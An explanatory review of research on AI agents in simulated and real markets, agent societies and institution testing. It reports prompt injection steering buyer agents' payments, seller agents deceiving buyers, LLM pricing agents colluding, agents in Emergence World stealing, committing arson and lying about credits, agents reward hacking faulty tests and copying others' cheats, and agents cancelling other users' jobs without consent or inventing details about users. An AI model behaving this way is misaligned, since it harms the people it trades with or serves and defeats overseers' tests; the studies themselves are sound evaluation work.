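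The models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and nobody appears to have published a rerun with newer ones. The closest later evidence comes from lists of options rather than offers that arrive one after another. In *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), 28 models chose between real New York hotels and saw each choice in two orders. Five small or weak models picked the hotel listed earlier 88–100% of the time. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, mostly chose based on the hotels themselves, though at least one still picked the earlier hotel in 81% of cases. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures how much extra an AI shopper will pay because of a marketing phrase, also found a strong bias toward options that came first. The preference for early options therefore persists, but it is much weaker in some models than in others.

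### Sellers that manipulate

Bansal and colleagues also let businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Some cited fake awards or reviews, some warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants, and others used prompt injection, which is text disguised as an instruction to the buyer's agent.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by the manipulation tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, although the strongest prompt injection had some effect on Gemini. Prompt injection often redirected all payments from GPT-4o and two small open models to the manipulative business. The small models also paid more to businesses with fake awards and reviews.

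False credentials can mislead even strong models. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), false signs of authority, such as an affiliation with a famous laboratory, reduced the accuracy of recommendations by Gemini 3 Pro, which is newer than any model in Magentic Marketplace, by up to 32.5 percentage points. Resistance to a few phrases in one market is therefore weak evidence of resistance to other phrases or in other markets.

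### A pilot with real goods

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded employees' real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend and traded for up to a week in a Slack channel without consulting the employee. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one that got an employee a snowboard identical to one they already owned. The employees then met to exchange the goods.

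The company ran three copies of the market alongside the real one, with the same people and goods, but no goods changed hands in the copies. In two of the four markets, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

For the same item, Opus earned an average of $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller (p = 0.030) and paid $2.45 less as a buyer (p = 0.015). The median price was $12. Someone who bought three items and sold three would therefore be about $15 better off with Opus. People also made about two more deals when Opus represented them. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

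A better price for one side is a worse price for the other, so this advantage would disappear if everyone switched to Opus. It may also be overstated. Anthropic points out that agents chose their own trading partners, and Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities.

The participants hardly seemed to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they gave deals made by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. They also ranked the four markets after seeing their results from each. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

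With only 28 people, the difference would be statistically significant only if at least 20 preferred the same model. Even if 70% of people in general preferred the Opus results, a survey of this size would reach 20 only about half the time. The survey is good evidence that the disadvantage was not obvious, but people may still have noticed it slightly.

The participants were volunteers who worked for the company that made the agents, and they traded with colleagues. This probably made them more satisfied, so the 46% who said they would pay for such a service may overstate demand among the public. It probably also made fraud less likely. The price gap is more trustworthy because it comes from selling the same goods in parallel markets with randomly assigned models, but it could be larger or smaller among strangers, or when one side is a business that could gain from exploiting the other.

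### Selling under pressure

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi et al., 2026) tested newer models in a less friendly setting. It simulated three resale markets with goods and prices from eBay listings. In each market, 100 agents using the same model traded for 30 simulated days. The study then copied the markets, switched 20 of the agents to a different model or kept them on the same one, and ran each copy for another week. Those 20 agents had ordinary instructions, sales targets with deadlines, or instructions to exploit other traders. Three markets, five models and three sets of instructions made 45 runs.

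All five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer under ordinary instructions, which required agents to list only items they owned. Adding sales targets and deadlines raised the number of these attempts from 71 to 107, although the new instructions included no request to break rules.

The models differed much more when the researchers told them to exploit others. The table gives the share of sellers' agreed deals that both sides confirmed as complete even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than the seller claimed.

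| Seller's model | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to exploit others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |

An evaluator who used only ordinary instructions would have found GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 about equally safe, even though GPT-5.4 would be far more helpful to a user who wants to cheat. Each combination of market, model and instructions ran only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

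The market's rules also made these failures more likely. The platform does not reserve an item when a seller accepts an offer, so the seller's agent has to keep track of which offers it has accepted. Reserving the item automatically would prevent many of the double sales.

Inspection matters even more. Across the five models, instructions to exploit others raised simulated earnings from $20 to $33 per agent per week. In the simulation, inspecting an item returned a quality value stored with its listing, and buyers could still go ahead with a bad deal. Wang and colleagues recalculated the earnings assuming that inspection would reveal missing or misdescribed items and that buyers would refuse them. Agents then earned $17.65 without the instructions and $18.18 with them, so cheating was hardly profitable.

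### Scoring agents by the customers they keep

In a real market, a customer who gets bad service can use another agent next time. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes scoring agents by the demand they attract and keep over many rounds. In each round, simulated users choose among competing agents, see how well the chosen agent did and adjust their preferences. The paper's agents answer questions, but the method could also apply to shopping agents.

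An agent's market share is the proportion of all requests it receives over a recent period. Its retention measures how often users return after trying it:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{requests the user gives this agent}}{\text{the user's next } m \text{ requests after first trying it}}$$

If someone tries a shopping agent and gives it six of their next ten tasks, retention for that user is 60%. The researchers average retention over all users who have tried the agent. The framework also measures market concentration by adding up the squares of the market shares. Shares of 60%, 30% and 10% give 3,600 + 900 + 100 = 4,600, while a monopoly gives 10,000.

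Kim and colleagues tried this with seven models, ten simulated users and 500 factual questions. Six models competed for 100 rounds, then the seventh joined them for another 100. The seventh model was Qwen3 in one simulation, which scored highest on the questions, and DeepSeek V3.2 in the other, which had a middling score. A model's "fair share" is proportional to its score.

| Model | Fair share | Share in rounds 101–200 when present from the start | Share in rounds 101–200 when it joined late |
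|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 28.9% | 57.8% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2% | 11.6% | 12.0% |

The study suggests that a new model struggles to win its fair share in a market that is already concentrated, but its figures only partly support this. Qwen3 did much better with an early start, while DeepSeek did about equally well whether it entered early or late. As a latecomer, DeepSeek came closer to its fair share than any other model in that market. With only ten users, chance may explain much of the difference. The evidence is clearer that the best model can win far more than its fair share, since users who can switch freely tend to move to it.

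These users always learned whether an answer was correct, but Project Deal suggests that people may not notice when their agent gets a worse price. A shopping agent could therefore overpay regularly and still keep its customers. Kim and colleagues intend their measures to complement accuracy scores. For a shopping agent, evaluators should also measure the quality of each purchase directly, as Magentic Marketplace does.

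The researchers suggest checking a simulation by comparing its ranking of agents with real download counts or market shares. Another check is to slow one agent down and see whether it loses customers, as it should.

### Agents that hire other agents

An agent may also pay another agent to do part of its work. *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) introduces a testbed for such labor markets, with 25 agents that use five inexpensive models. Each agent has one of five skills, such as data science. An agent cannot do the tasks its owner gives it, so it has to post them, and other agents submit sealed bids with a price and a plan. The employer chooses a bid, inspects the finished work without knowing its true score, and pays between half and all of the agreed price. Every six rounds, the market removes the poorest agent and copies the richest.

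The employer receives a reward for each completed contract:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{B \times m \times c}{s}$$

Here c is what a baseline model spends on the task and s is its success rate, so harder tasks pay more. The markup m is 5, and B is the number of similar pieces of work in one contract. If the baseline model spends $0.10 and succeeds half the time, a contract for ten pieces is worth 10 × 5 × $0.10 / 0.5 = $10. Contracts covered ten pieces because the payment for a single small task could not cover the cost of the extra tokens used to write bids, choose among them and judge the work.

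The market ran ten times, for 24 rounds each time, with tasks from a pool of 234. Surplus per completed task (the quality-adjusted value of the work minus the computing cost) was 1.58 times as high as when agents did their own tasks. Wealth was also more equal. However, employers were poor judges of mediocre work. For work that earned some credit but scored below 0.5 out of 1, payment was only weakly correlated with quality (r = 0.16). Of the pieces that scored at least 0.5, 14% earned less than 95% of the agreed price.

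The setup made gains from trade likely, since agents could not share their skills and the researchers set the value of every task. The 1.58 figure is therefore a poor forecast for a real labor market. Comparisons between rules within the simulation are more useful. When Liu and colleagues let agents see their counterparts' model families, trade between families fell sharply, and neither quality nor wealth improved. Replacing agents six times as fast reduced both quality and wealth.

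### Do sellers' agents keep prices high?

Competing sellers can keep prices high without an agreement if each expects a price cut to start a price war. Economists call this tacit collusion. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, a paper in the *American Economic Review*, showed that pricing programs using Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error, could learn to collude this way without communicating.

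*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that language models set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small changes to the prompt affected how high prices went. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that Fish and colleagues also inserted concerns about price wars into an agent's written reasoning and reran the experiment from that point. Prices were significantly higher afterwards, which suggests that this reasoning helps cause the high prices.

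Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, provide the best evidence on when such collusion breaks down. They start from a standard model with two sellers. Each seller earns π<sub>high</sub> per period while both keep prices high. A seller that undercuts the other earns π<sub>cut</sub> once, and after that both earn only the competitive profit, π<sub>comp</sub>. Keeping the price high pays if

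$$\frac{\pi_{\text{high}}}{1-\delta} \ge \pi_{\text{cut}} + \frac{\delta\,\pi_{\text{comp}}}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{or} \quad \delta \ge \frac{\pi_{\text{cut}}-\pi_{\text{high}}}{\pi_{\text{cut}}-\pi_{\text{comp}}}$$

where δ is how much the seller values a dollar in the next period compared with a dollar now. Suppose the three profits are $10, $14 and $6. Undercutting gains $4 once and then loses $4 in every later period, so a seller keeps its price high if δ is at least 0.5. Less patient sellers undercut. Collusion is also harder when a seller can't see its rival's prices, because it then can't reliably detect a price cut and retaliate.

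To test these predictions, the researchers had agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 set prices over many periods. The agents saw their own prices, sales and profits, but did not know how demand depended on price. The researchers made them more or less patient by prompting them to maximize profit over a longer or shorter time. Most agents could also see their rivals' past prices.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
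|---|---|
| Two impatient agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one impatient agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that is still learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
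| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between the sellers weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. With three sellers, the agents still settled on a high price but took longer to do so. With five sellers, collusion did not last. If a few shops used the same pricing agent and could see one another's prices, a shopping agent might therefore pay too much even if it always found the cheapest shop.

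Keppo and colleagues confirmed their main qualitative findings with GPT-5-mini and found that instructions to avoid collusion affected the agents' behavior. However, their market uses a fixed formula to determine how much each seller sells, so it has no buyers' agents that can bargain, wait or look elsewhere. Adding shopping agents could make high prices harder to maintain, but sellers could also exploit those agents' biases.

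Agents that can talk to each other may collude openly. In *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sellers in a simulated auction had an optional chat channel. Models from every major developer used it to form cartels, and one agent suggested that they "set all asks at 63 next cycle". The prompt didn't mention collusion, but it gave agents only one goal, to maximize profit. Agents told to obey competition law might behave differently.

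### Which findings recur across designs?

Models differ greatly in almost all of these markets, with real and simulated goods and in both buying and selling. Kireyev found large differences even in plain hotel bookings, where average prices ranged from $247 to $393 a night depending on which model chose from the same options. Evaluators can therefore expect the choice of model to matter in a future market, but they can't assume that a model that buys well will also sell honestly.

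High prices also recur in markets with different kinds of pricing software. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which language models chose how much to produce instead of what to charge, and divided the products among themselves without communicating, so the tendency is probably not specific to one protocol. Its size depends on the setup, since adding two sellers to a market of three reduced the price increase from 36% to 3%.

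Other results probably depend more on a particular rule. Double sales can happen only on a platform that doesn't reserve items, and underpayment in Diagon can happen only because employers can withhold half the price. The large losses from longer search results come from one market and from 2025 models. Researchers would have to see the same result with a different rule or model before attributing it to agents in general.

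*When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) describes a result that failed such a check. In a simulated market, guardrails, which restrict what agents may do, seemed to have a strong benefit, but most of this benefit depended on the scaffold, the software around the model. The sellers' profits also did not rise and fall consistently with changes to their incentives, so the simulation was a poor basis for predicting how profit-seeking sellers would respond to a rule.

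Before studying collusion, Keppo and colleagues tested their seller agents in simple markets where the most profitable price and the competitive price were known. The agents came within 5% of both. Evaluators can run a similar test on the seller agents before letting a shopping agent into the market.

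## How do agents behave in groups that run for days or weeks?

Agents in groups that stay together share files, remember one another and sometimes change the rules they work under, unlike agents in a market, which meet to trade and then move on. The other members of such a group may change how an agent behaves, which is called a population effect. To detect this effect, an evaluator has to observe the same agent in groups with different members. Simulations that run for weeks rarely allow a clean comparison, and the best-controlled experiments last only a few rounds of work.

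### The first simulated towns

Research on societies of language-model agents largely began with Smallville, a simulated town that a Stanford team presented in 2023. Its 25 characters stored memories, rated their importance and drew broader conclusions from them. The runs covered at most a week of simulated time.

In 2024, Altera's Project Sid placed AI agents in the video game Minecraft. Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), a Chinese article on agent societies, describes one of the project's experiments, in which 30 agents had 20 minutes to survive and build up a village. Nobody assigned jobs, but the researchers could sort the agents' goals and actions into 15 roles, such as farmer, miner and guard. When they removed the component that let agents recognize one another's goals, the agents no longer kept to stable roles. The roles also varied with the village's shared goal, with scouts and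 strategists in a village focused on defense and curators and collectors in one focused on art.

Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, a long-running group of agents that have their own virtual computers and a group chat. They pursue goals such as opening merchandise stores. In little more than a year, the group grew from four agents running two hours a day to 27 running eight hours a day.

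### Fifteen days in Emergence World

Akkil and colleagues at Emergence AI ran five copies of a simulated town, each with ten agents. Four of the towns each used a different model, and the fifth used all four.

What an agent can do depends on where it is and what has happened. It has to be at the town hall to vote and at the library to do research, and it can accept an invitation only after receiving one. The software blocks any action that doesn't meet its conditions, whatever the agent says. Each agent keeps a log of events, a diary of its own summaries and a record of its relationships.

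Every agent starts with three credits. Its energy falls constantly, recharging costs credits, and an agent whose energy reaches zero is permanently removed. According to Huxiu, the agents vote every two days on who has contributed most, and the top three receive credits. Agents can also give credits away or steal them. Proposals at the town hall can add a rule or a tool, or create or remove an agent. A proposal passes with 70% in favor, and an administrator program then carries it out.

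| Town | Agents left after 15 days | Crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favor |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Moderate number of votes, 55–85% in favor |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all gone within about four days) | 183 | Few proposals, high approval |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all gone within a week) | 2 | No votes |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 or 352 | Most votes of any town, close to 55% in favor |

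The crimes counted are successful punches, thefts and arson attacks. For the mixed town, Huxiu reports 352 crimes, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The paper also puts one agent's arson attacks at 56 in one passage and 28 in another, so the mixed town's counts are uncertain.

Which town looks safest depends on the measure. By crime alone, the GPT-5-mini town is almost as safe as the Claude town, but its agents did so little that they failed to earn the credits they needed to survive. The Claude town had no crime but the most confirmed lies. Akkil and colleagues checked suspicious messages against the credit records and found 18 in which a Claude town agent claimed to have no credits when it still had some. Most of these messages also begged for credits, and many were the same lie sent to several agents. The town also had ten agents active for the full 15 days, so its agents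 may not have lied unusually often per action. Its 98% approval rate is not clearly a good sign either, since the researchers regard anything above 85% as rubber-stamping.

### Did the mixed town change its agents?

Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. Their main evidence is the share of each model's actions that broke explicit rules.

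| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Using R for the rate of a behavior, as before, the population effect is

$$\text{population effect} = R(\text{agent}, \text{group A}) - R(\text{agent}, \text{group B})$$

provided that everything except the group stays the same. For Grok, the difference is about −4 percentage points, but more than the group changed. In its own town, Grok filled all ten roles, including a "conflict mediator" whose instructions recommended physical confrontations. That agent was in a fight within hours. In the mixed town, Grok filled only three roles, and a Gemini agent was the mediator. The Grok town also collapsed within days, so its rate comes from a much shorter period. A fairer comparison would use the same three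 roles over the same days.

The Gemini figures mostly reflect two agents, Flora and Mira, which committed 91% of the mixed town's crimes by the paper's count. Rates for the three Gemini agents there ranged from 0.6% to 7.8%, a far wider gap than the one between the two towns. The paper suggests that crime in the mixed town may have leveled off because the agents developed some restraint. But Huxiu reports that the residents voted 4–1 to expel Flora and Mira, with Mira casting the deciding vote. If the expulsion happened early enough, it alone would explain the leveling off.

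The best evidence that neighbors affect an agent's behavior is a single episode. Kade, an agent running on Claude, committed no crimes in 1,826 actions in the Claude town. In the mixed town, Flora burned down Kade's home and the library twice, and Kade then threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. These were Kade's only offenses in 4,122 actions. At that rate, an agent would get through 1,826 actions without an offense about a quarter of the time, so the difference in Kade's behavior between the towns could, on its own, be chance. However, the other nine agents in the Claude town also committed no crimes, and the timing of Kade's offenses strongly suggests retaliation.

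### How far can Emergence World be trusted?

The setup made crime easy by giving agents tools called "punch_agent", "steal_compute_credits" and "arson_building", with descriptions that labeled the acts illegal or criminal. The general instructions also told agents that they could gain influence by asserting dominance, and gave punching as an example before adding that violence was criminal. The results therefore show how often a model chooses a crime from a list, but are much weaker evidence of whether an agent would find a harmful method by itself.

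The comparison between companies is also uneven. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a mid-range model, while the other three are their makers' smaller or faster versions, and Grok ran without its reasoning mode. A larger model from the same company might have behaved quite differently.

Outside researchers have broader doubts about simulated societies. Huxiu describes an audit of 576 simulations in which about half of the prompts contained constraints that could affect or even determine the result.

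Akkil and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They say they included the crime tools to create moral dilemmas, and that their results illustrate what can happen but do not rank the models or establish causes. Their published figures come from a single run per town. They ran each configuration several times, however, and report that the numbers varied but the kind of outcome stayed the same.

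The company's researchers say the agents turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities, according to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*. The results don't fit this explanation well, since five agents in the Grok town had broken rules by the end of the first day, while the Claude agents committed no crimes in 15 days.

### What a comparison group adds

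Researchers can start many copies of an agent on the same problem and change only one thing for some of them. The other copies are a comparison group that shows how often a behavior occurs without the change. If the agents differ, for instance in their roles, assigning them to conditions at random keeps those differences from consistently favoring one condition.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used such comparisons in 17 preregistered experiments. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code for specific test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Honest agents failed the test or reported it, while cheating agents usually wrote code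 that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

Agents that used the model GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The team instructions said that code that passes the visible tests is accepted, and this sentence was enough to cause the first cheats. When Vaid gave it to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they saw an empty record without the sentence.

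Other agents' cheating did matter later. In one experiment, Vaid planted records with different numbers of accepted cheats. The table shows the share of agents that then cheated.

| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

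Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated too. Agents could still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass a test that honest code fails. Warnings worked better, but only if they came early enough. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not show whether the cheat had been accepted, and 82% cheated if it showed that the cheat had been accepted.

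For groups that run for weeks, it matters whether seeing an accepted cheat has a lasting effect on agents. Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A long-running agent that keeps its full history may therefore be influenced by an accepted cheat for longer than one that regularly hands over to a new copy.

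Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round. Cheating among the others rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, and reached only 12% when they posted warnings. These figures come from one programming problem. No agent cheated on a second problem, which about a third of the agents worked on. Four-fifths of the agents in the study used GPT-5.6 Luna, and no experiment ran for more than a few rounds, so the rates may not apply to other models or to groups that work together for weeks.

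### Teams with a common goal

A group can also become less safe without any member cheating. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all using the same Claude model. The single agent and the team each had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

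The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Within that budget, the program could treat at most 14 of the 100 test patients, but 28 had sepsis. Since no program could meet both goals, the result shows which goal the agents favored.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 1 to 5 points for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. On a second task, in which agents built a news recommender and had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models.

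Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. The programmers tended to stop once they had finished their own modules. Compared with single agents, teams were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it harmed patients, or to try to fix the problem once they had noticed. When the researchers adjusted for these three behaviors, the average gap across models shrank from 24 points to 4. That estimate may overstate how much the behaviors explain, because the model that labeled the logs was told how each run had ended and may have been more likely to report neglect in runs that ended badly.

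The evidence on the remedies is stronger, because the researchers chose which teams received them. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file, raised the share of caught cases by an average of 26 percentage points. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points. Neither peer review nor a group chat reliably helped. For the recommender, neglect consistently explained the gap only for Opus 4.7.

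### Agents that serve different people

Often, each agent in a group works for a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared such teams with a single coordinator that served everyone, using 77 scenarios in four simulated settings. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers each asked an agent to run computing jobs overnight, and their shared budget could not cover every job. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator completed work worth 64% of the best possible total. Teams achieved 30% when their agents could message each other and 7% when they could not.

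Many agents did nothing. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of 16. GPT and Qwen agents also often canceled or shrank other agents' jobs without consent, which Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a group's total output is a poor measure of how its members treat one another.

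The coordinator had an advantage because it saw every request and had no reason to favor one person, whereas each team agent started with only its own user's request. Some of the gap therefore comes from agents doing what their users asked. The gap still matters, and a test with a single user would miss it.

In another setting, agents placed a shared food order or booked a trip, and one person had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honored the request about twice as often as the teams that could exchange messages. The request was nearly always sent before the order was placed, but in a third to a half of runs the agent placing the order had not yet received it.

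Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with several remedies. Rerunning Opus 5's failed cases with no change succeeded in 45.5% of them, and letting only one lead agent check out did little better, at 47.4%. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages succeeded in 73.1%. Much of the problem therefore probably lay in the timing of the messages rather than in the agents' goals.

Agents can also get in each other's way because they are too similar. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents that ran on the same model tended to respond in the same way to a shared traffic warning, even when their past experiences differed. Each agent's choice was plausible, but together they left the better road underused. Groups that mixed people and agents had lower total costs than groups of agents alone.

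### A month in a California village

In June 2026, agents served real people at Edge Esmeralda, a temporary village in Northern California where participants stay for up to four weeks. Anyone staying several days could claim a personal agent that recommended events, signed its user up for them and negotiated introductions with other agents. The organizers' own account, Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, reports that people sent 4,866 recorded messages to 239 agents, about 20 per agent.

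The matching system identified 9,688 possible connections and suggested 572 to residents, who accepted 147. The organizers say only that the people involved began chatting, though Huxiu's summary describes 147 in-person meetings. For accepted connections, the agents negotiated for a median of 4.9 seconds, and the median time from finding a match to both people agreeing was 20 hours.

This difference in speed created a problem that no single agent would have caused. Introductions and event suggestions that each looked worthwhile could together fill a person's schedule. After one talk, four or five people messaged the researcher Ivan Vendrov to ask for a meeting, and just arranging the meetings became a burden. A test that scored each introduction separately would have counted them all as successes.

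The pilot also exposed more ordinary failures. The hosting system was overloaded when dozens of people tried to create agents at once, and agents used up shared credits. Some agents invented details about their users or attributed made-up ideas to them. In a separate project at the village, AI personas that residents had set up divided $10,000 among proposals, and nobody asked the residents to confirm the final allocation.

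It is unclear how many of the 147 pairs would have met anyway. In its plan for the experiment, Edge Esmeralda (2026) predicted that people with active agents would make more new acquaintances than people with inactive ones. Even if they did, the reason might be that sociable people use their agents more. The organizers could have reduced this problem by turning on introductions for a random half of the residents at first and for the rest two weeks later. The comparison would still be imperfect, because every introduction involves a second person who might belong to the other half.

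### Do single-agent tests predict behavior in groups?

A group can change which model is safer, so evaluators can't correct for its effect by adding a fixed amount to each model's cheating rate. In Vaid's experiment with planted records, GPT-4.1 cheated less often than GPT-5.6 Terra when the models could see no cheat, but more often when they could see one. Results from one group also may not apply to another. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat in Vaid's tests, but Vaid cites a study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

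A low rate for one agent can also turn into a high rate for a group. If each of n agents starts cheating with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is

$$P(\text{at least one cheat}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

GPT-5.6 Luna cheats at a rate of 7% when it works alone. If each agent in a team cheated independently at that rate, the chance that at least one would cheat would be 25% in a team of four and 69% in a team of 16. The true chance is probably lower, because agents tend to cheat on the same problems. But if the system accepts even one cheat, most of the agents that see it are likely to copy it.

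Evaluators can learn part of this without running a whole group. Several of Vaid's experiments replaced the teammates with a prepared file. An evaluator could test the shopping agent the same way. Some copies would see a log in which other buyers' agents falsely reported working laptops as broken and got refunds, and other copies would see a log of honest claims. This would show whether the agent imitates the false claims, but not how often a first false claim appears or how sellers respond after thousands of them.

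Answering those questions requires long runs with many agents. Evaluators would have to repeat a simulation like Emergence World many times, shuffling which model plays which role in each run, to separate the effect of the other agents in the group from the effects of an agent's own model and role.

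## Can new rules and institutions be tested on agents before adoption?

To test a proposed rule, an evaluator runs the same agents, with the same goals, under the old rule and the new one. Most simulations of markets and groups instead keep the rules the same and vary the agents.

The rules that make up an institution, such as a law or a marketplace's terms of service, fix who may do what, who learns what, and what follows. In a simulation, each part becomes a setting that the evaluator can change. These are invented examples for the shopping agent's market:

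| What the rule fixes | Setting in the simulation | Old rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may do what | Hours in which a buyer can cancel | 0 | 24 |
| Who learns what | Whether buyers' agents see a seller's past disputes | No | Yes |
| What follows | Who pays when an agent exceeds its budget | The customer | The agent's developer |

Enforcement needs settings too, such as the chance that the marketplace notices a violation.

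### Markets in the laboratory

Economists were testing market rules on paid volunteers long before language models existed. Guala (2007), in *How to Do Things with Experimental Economics*, explains the framework they use:

$$\text{outcome} = f(\text{environment}, \text{institution})$$

The environment includes the goods, the traders, their preferences and production costs. If the environment stays the same while the institution changes, any consistent difference in outcome is due to the rules.

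In a real market, nobody can observe what a good is worth to each buyer, so experimenters assign the values themselves. In one of Guala's examples, 30 sellers and 30 buyers can each trade one unit. A unit costs 10 tokens to produce for 20 of the sellers and 30 tokens for the other 10. The experimenter pays 10 of the buyers 35 tokens for a unit they buy, and pays the other 20 buyers 15 tokens. Everyone exchanges their tokens for money afterwards, which gives them a reason to take these values seriously.

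The experimenter can then calculate the best possible result. The 20 cheap sellers should supply the ten buyers with the high value and ten of the others, for a total gain of 10 × 35 + 10 × 15 − 20 × 10 = 300 tokens. If a trading rule leads one expensive seller to take a cheap seller's place, the gain falls to 280, which is 93% of the maximum. The experimenter can compare this percentage with the one for a different rule. The invented customers in Magentic Marketplace serve the same purpose.

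### Testing the US spectrum auctions

In 1993 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was deciding how to auction radio licenses for mobile communication services. The design was difficult because the value of a license can depend on which others a company owns. Suppose two neighboring licenses are worth $10 million each on their own but $30 million together. A company that bids $14 million for each might win only one and lose $4 million.

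Plott (1997), in *Laboratory Experimental Testbeds*, describes how economists used experiments in designing and running the FCC's license auctions. They first tested broad rules that the FCC might adopt, then helped develop the auction software, and finally used their findings to manage the first auctions and interpret the results. Researchers ran more than 130 controlled auctions while the FCC and others debated the design. The FCC chose an auction in which all the licenses in a sale are open for bidding at once over many rounds, so companies can change their plans as prices rise.

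Mapping Ignorance's *Economics and the success of the spectrum auctions* reports that some participants in the experiments kept bidding when they should have dropped out, more often when they could see that their competitors were still in. Theory had not predicted these price bubbles, and there seems to be no theoretical explanation for them.

Students at the California Institute of Technology also tested the software. They first played the role of companies with assigned values, then took part again solely to find ways to manipulate the auction. A separate program repeated the FCC's calculations to check them. Evaluators of AI agents could easily copy the students' second exercise by telling some agents to look for ways around a proposed rule.

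Later experiments compared the FCC's auction with alternatives. *Theory, Experiment and the Federal Communications Commission Spectrum Auctions* (Banks, Olson and colleagues) tested an auction that allowed bids for packages of licenses. It produced better allocations when licenses were worth more together than separately, but it took much longer to finish. In another set of experiments for the FCC (2007), seven bidders competed for 18 licenses in four versions of the auction.

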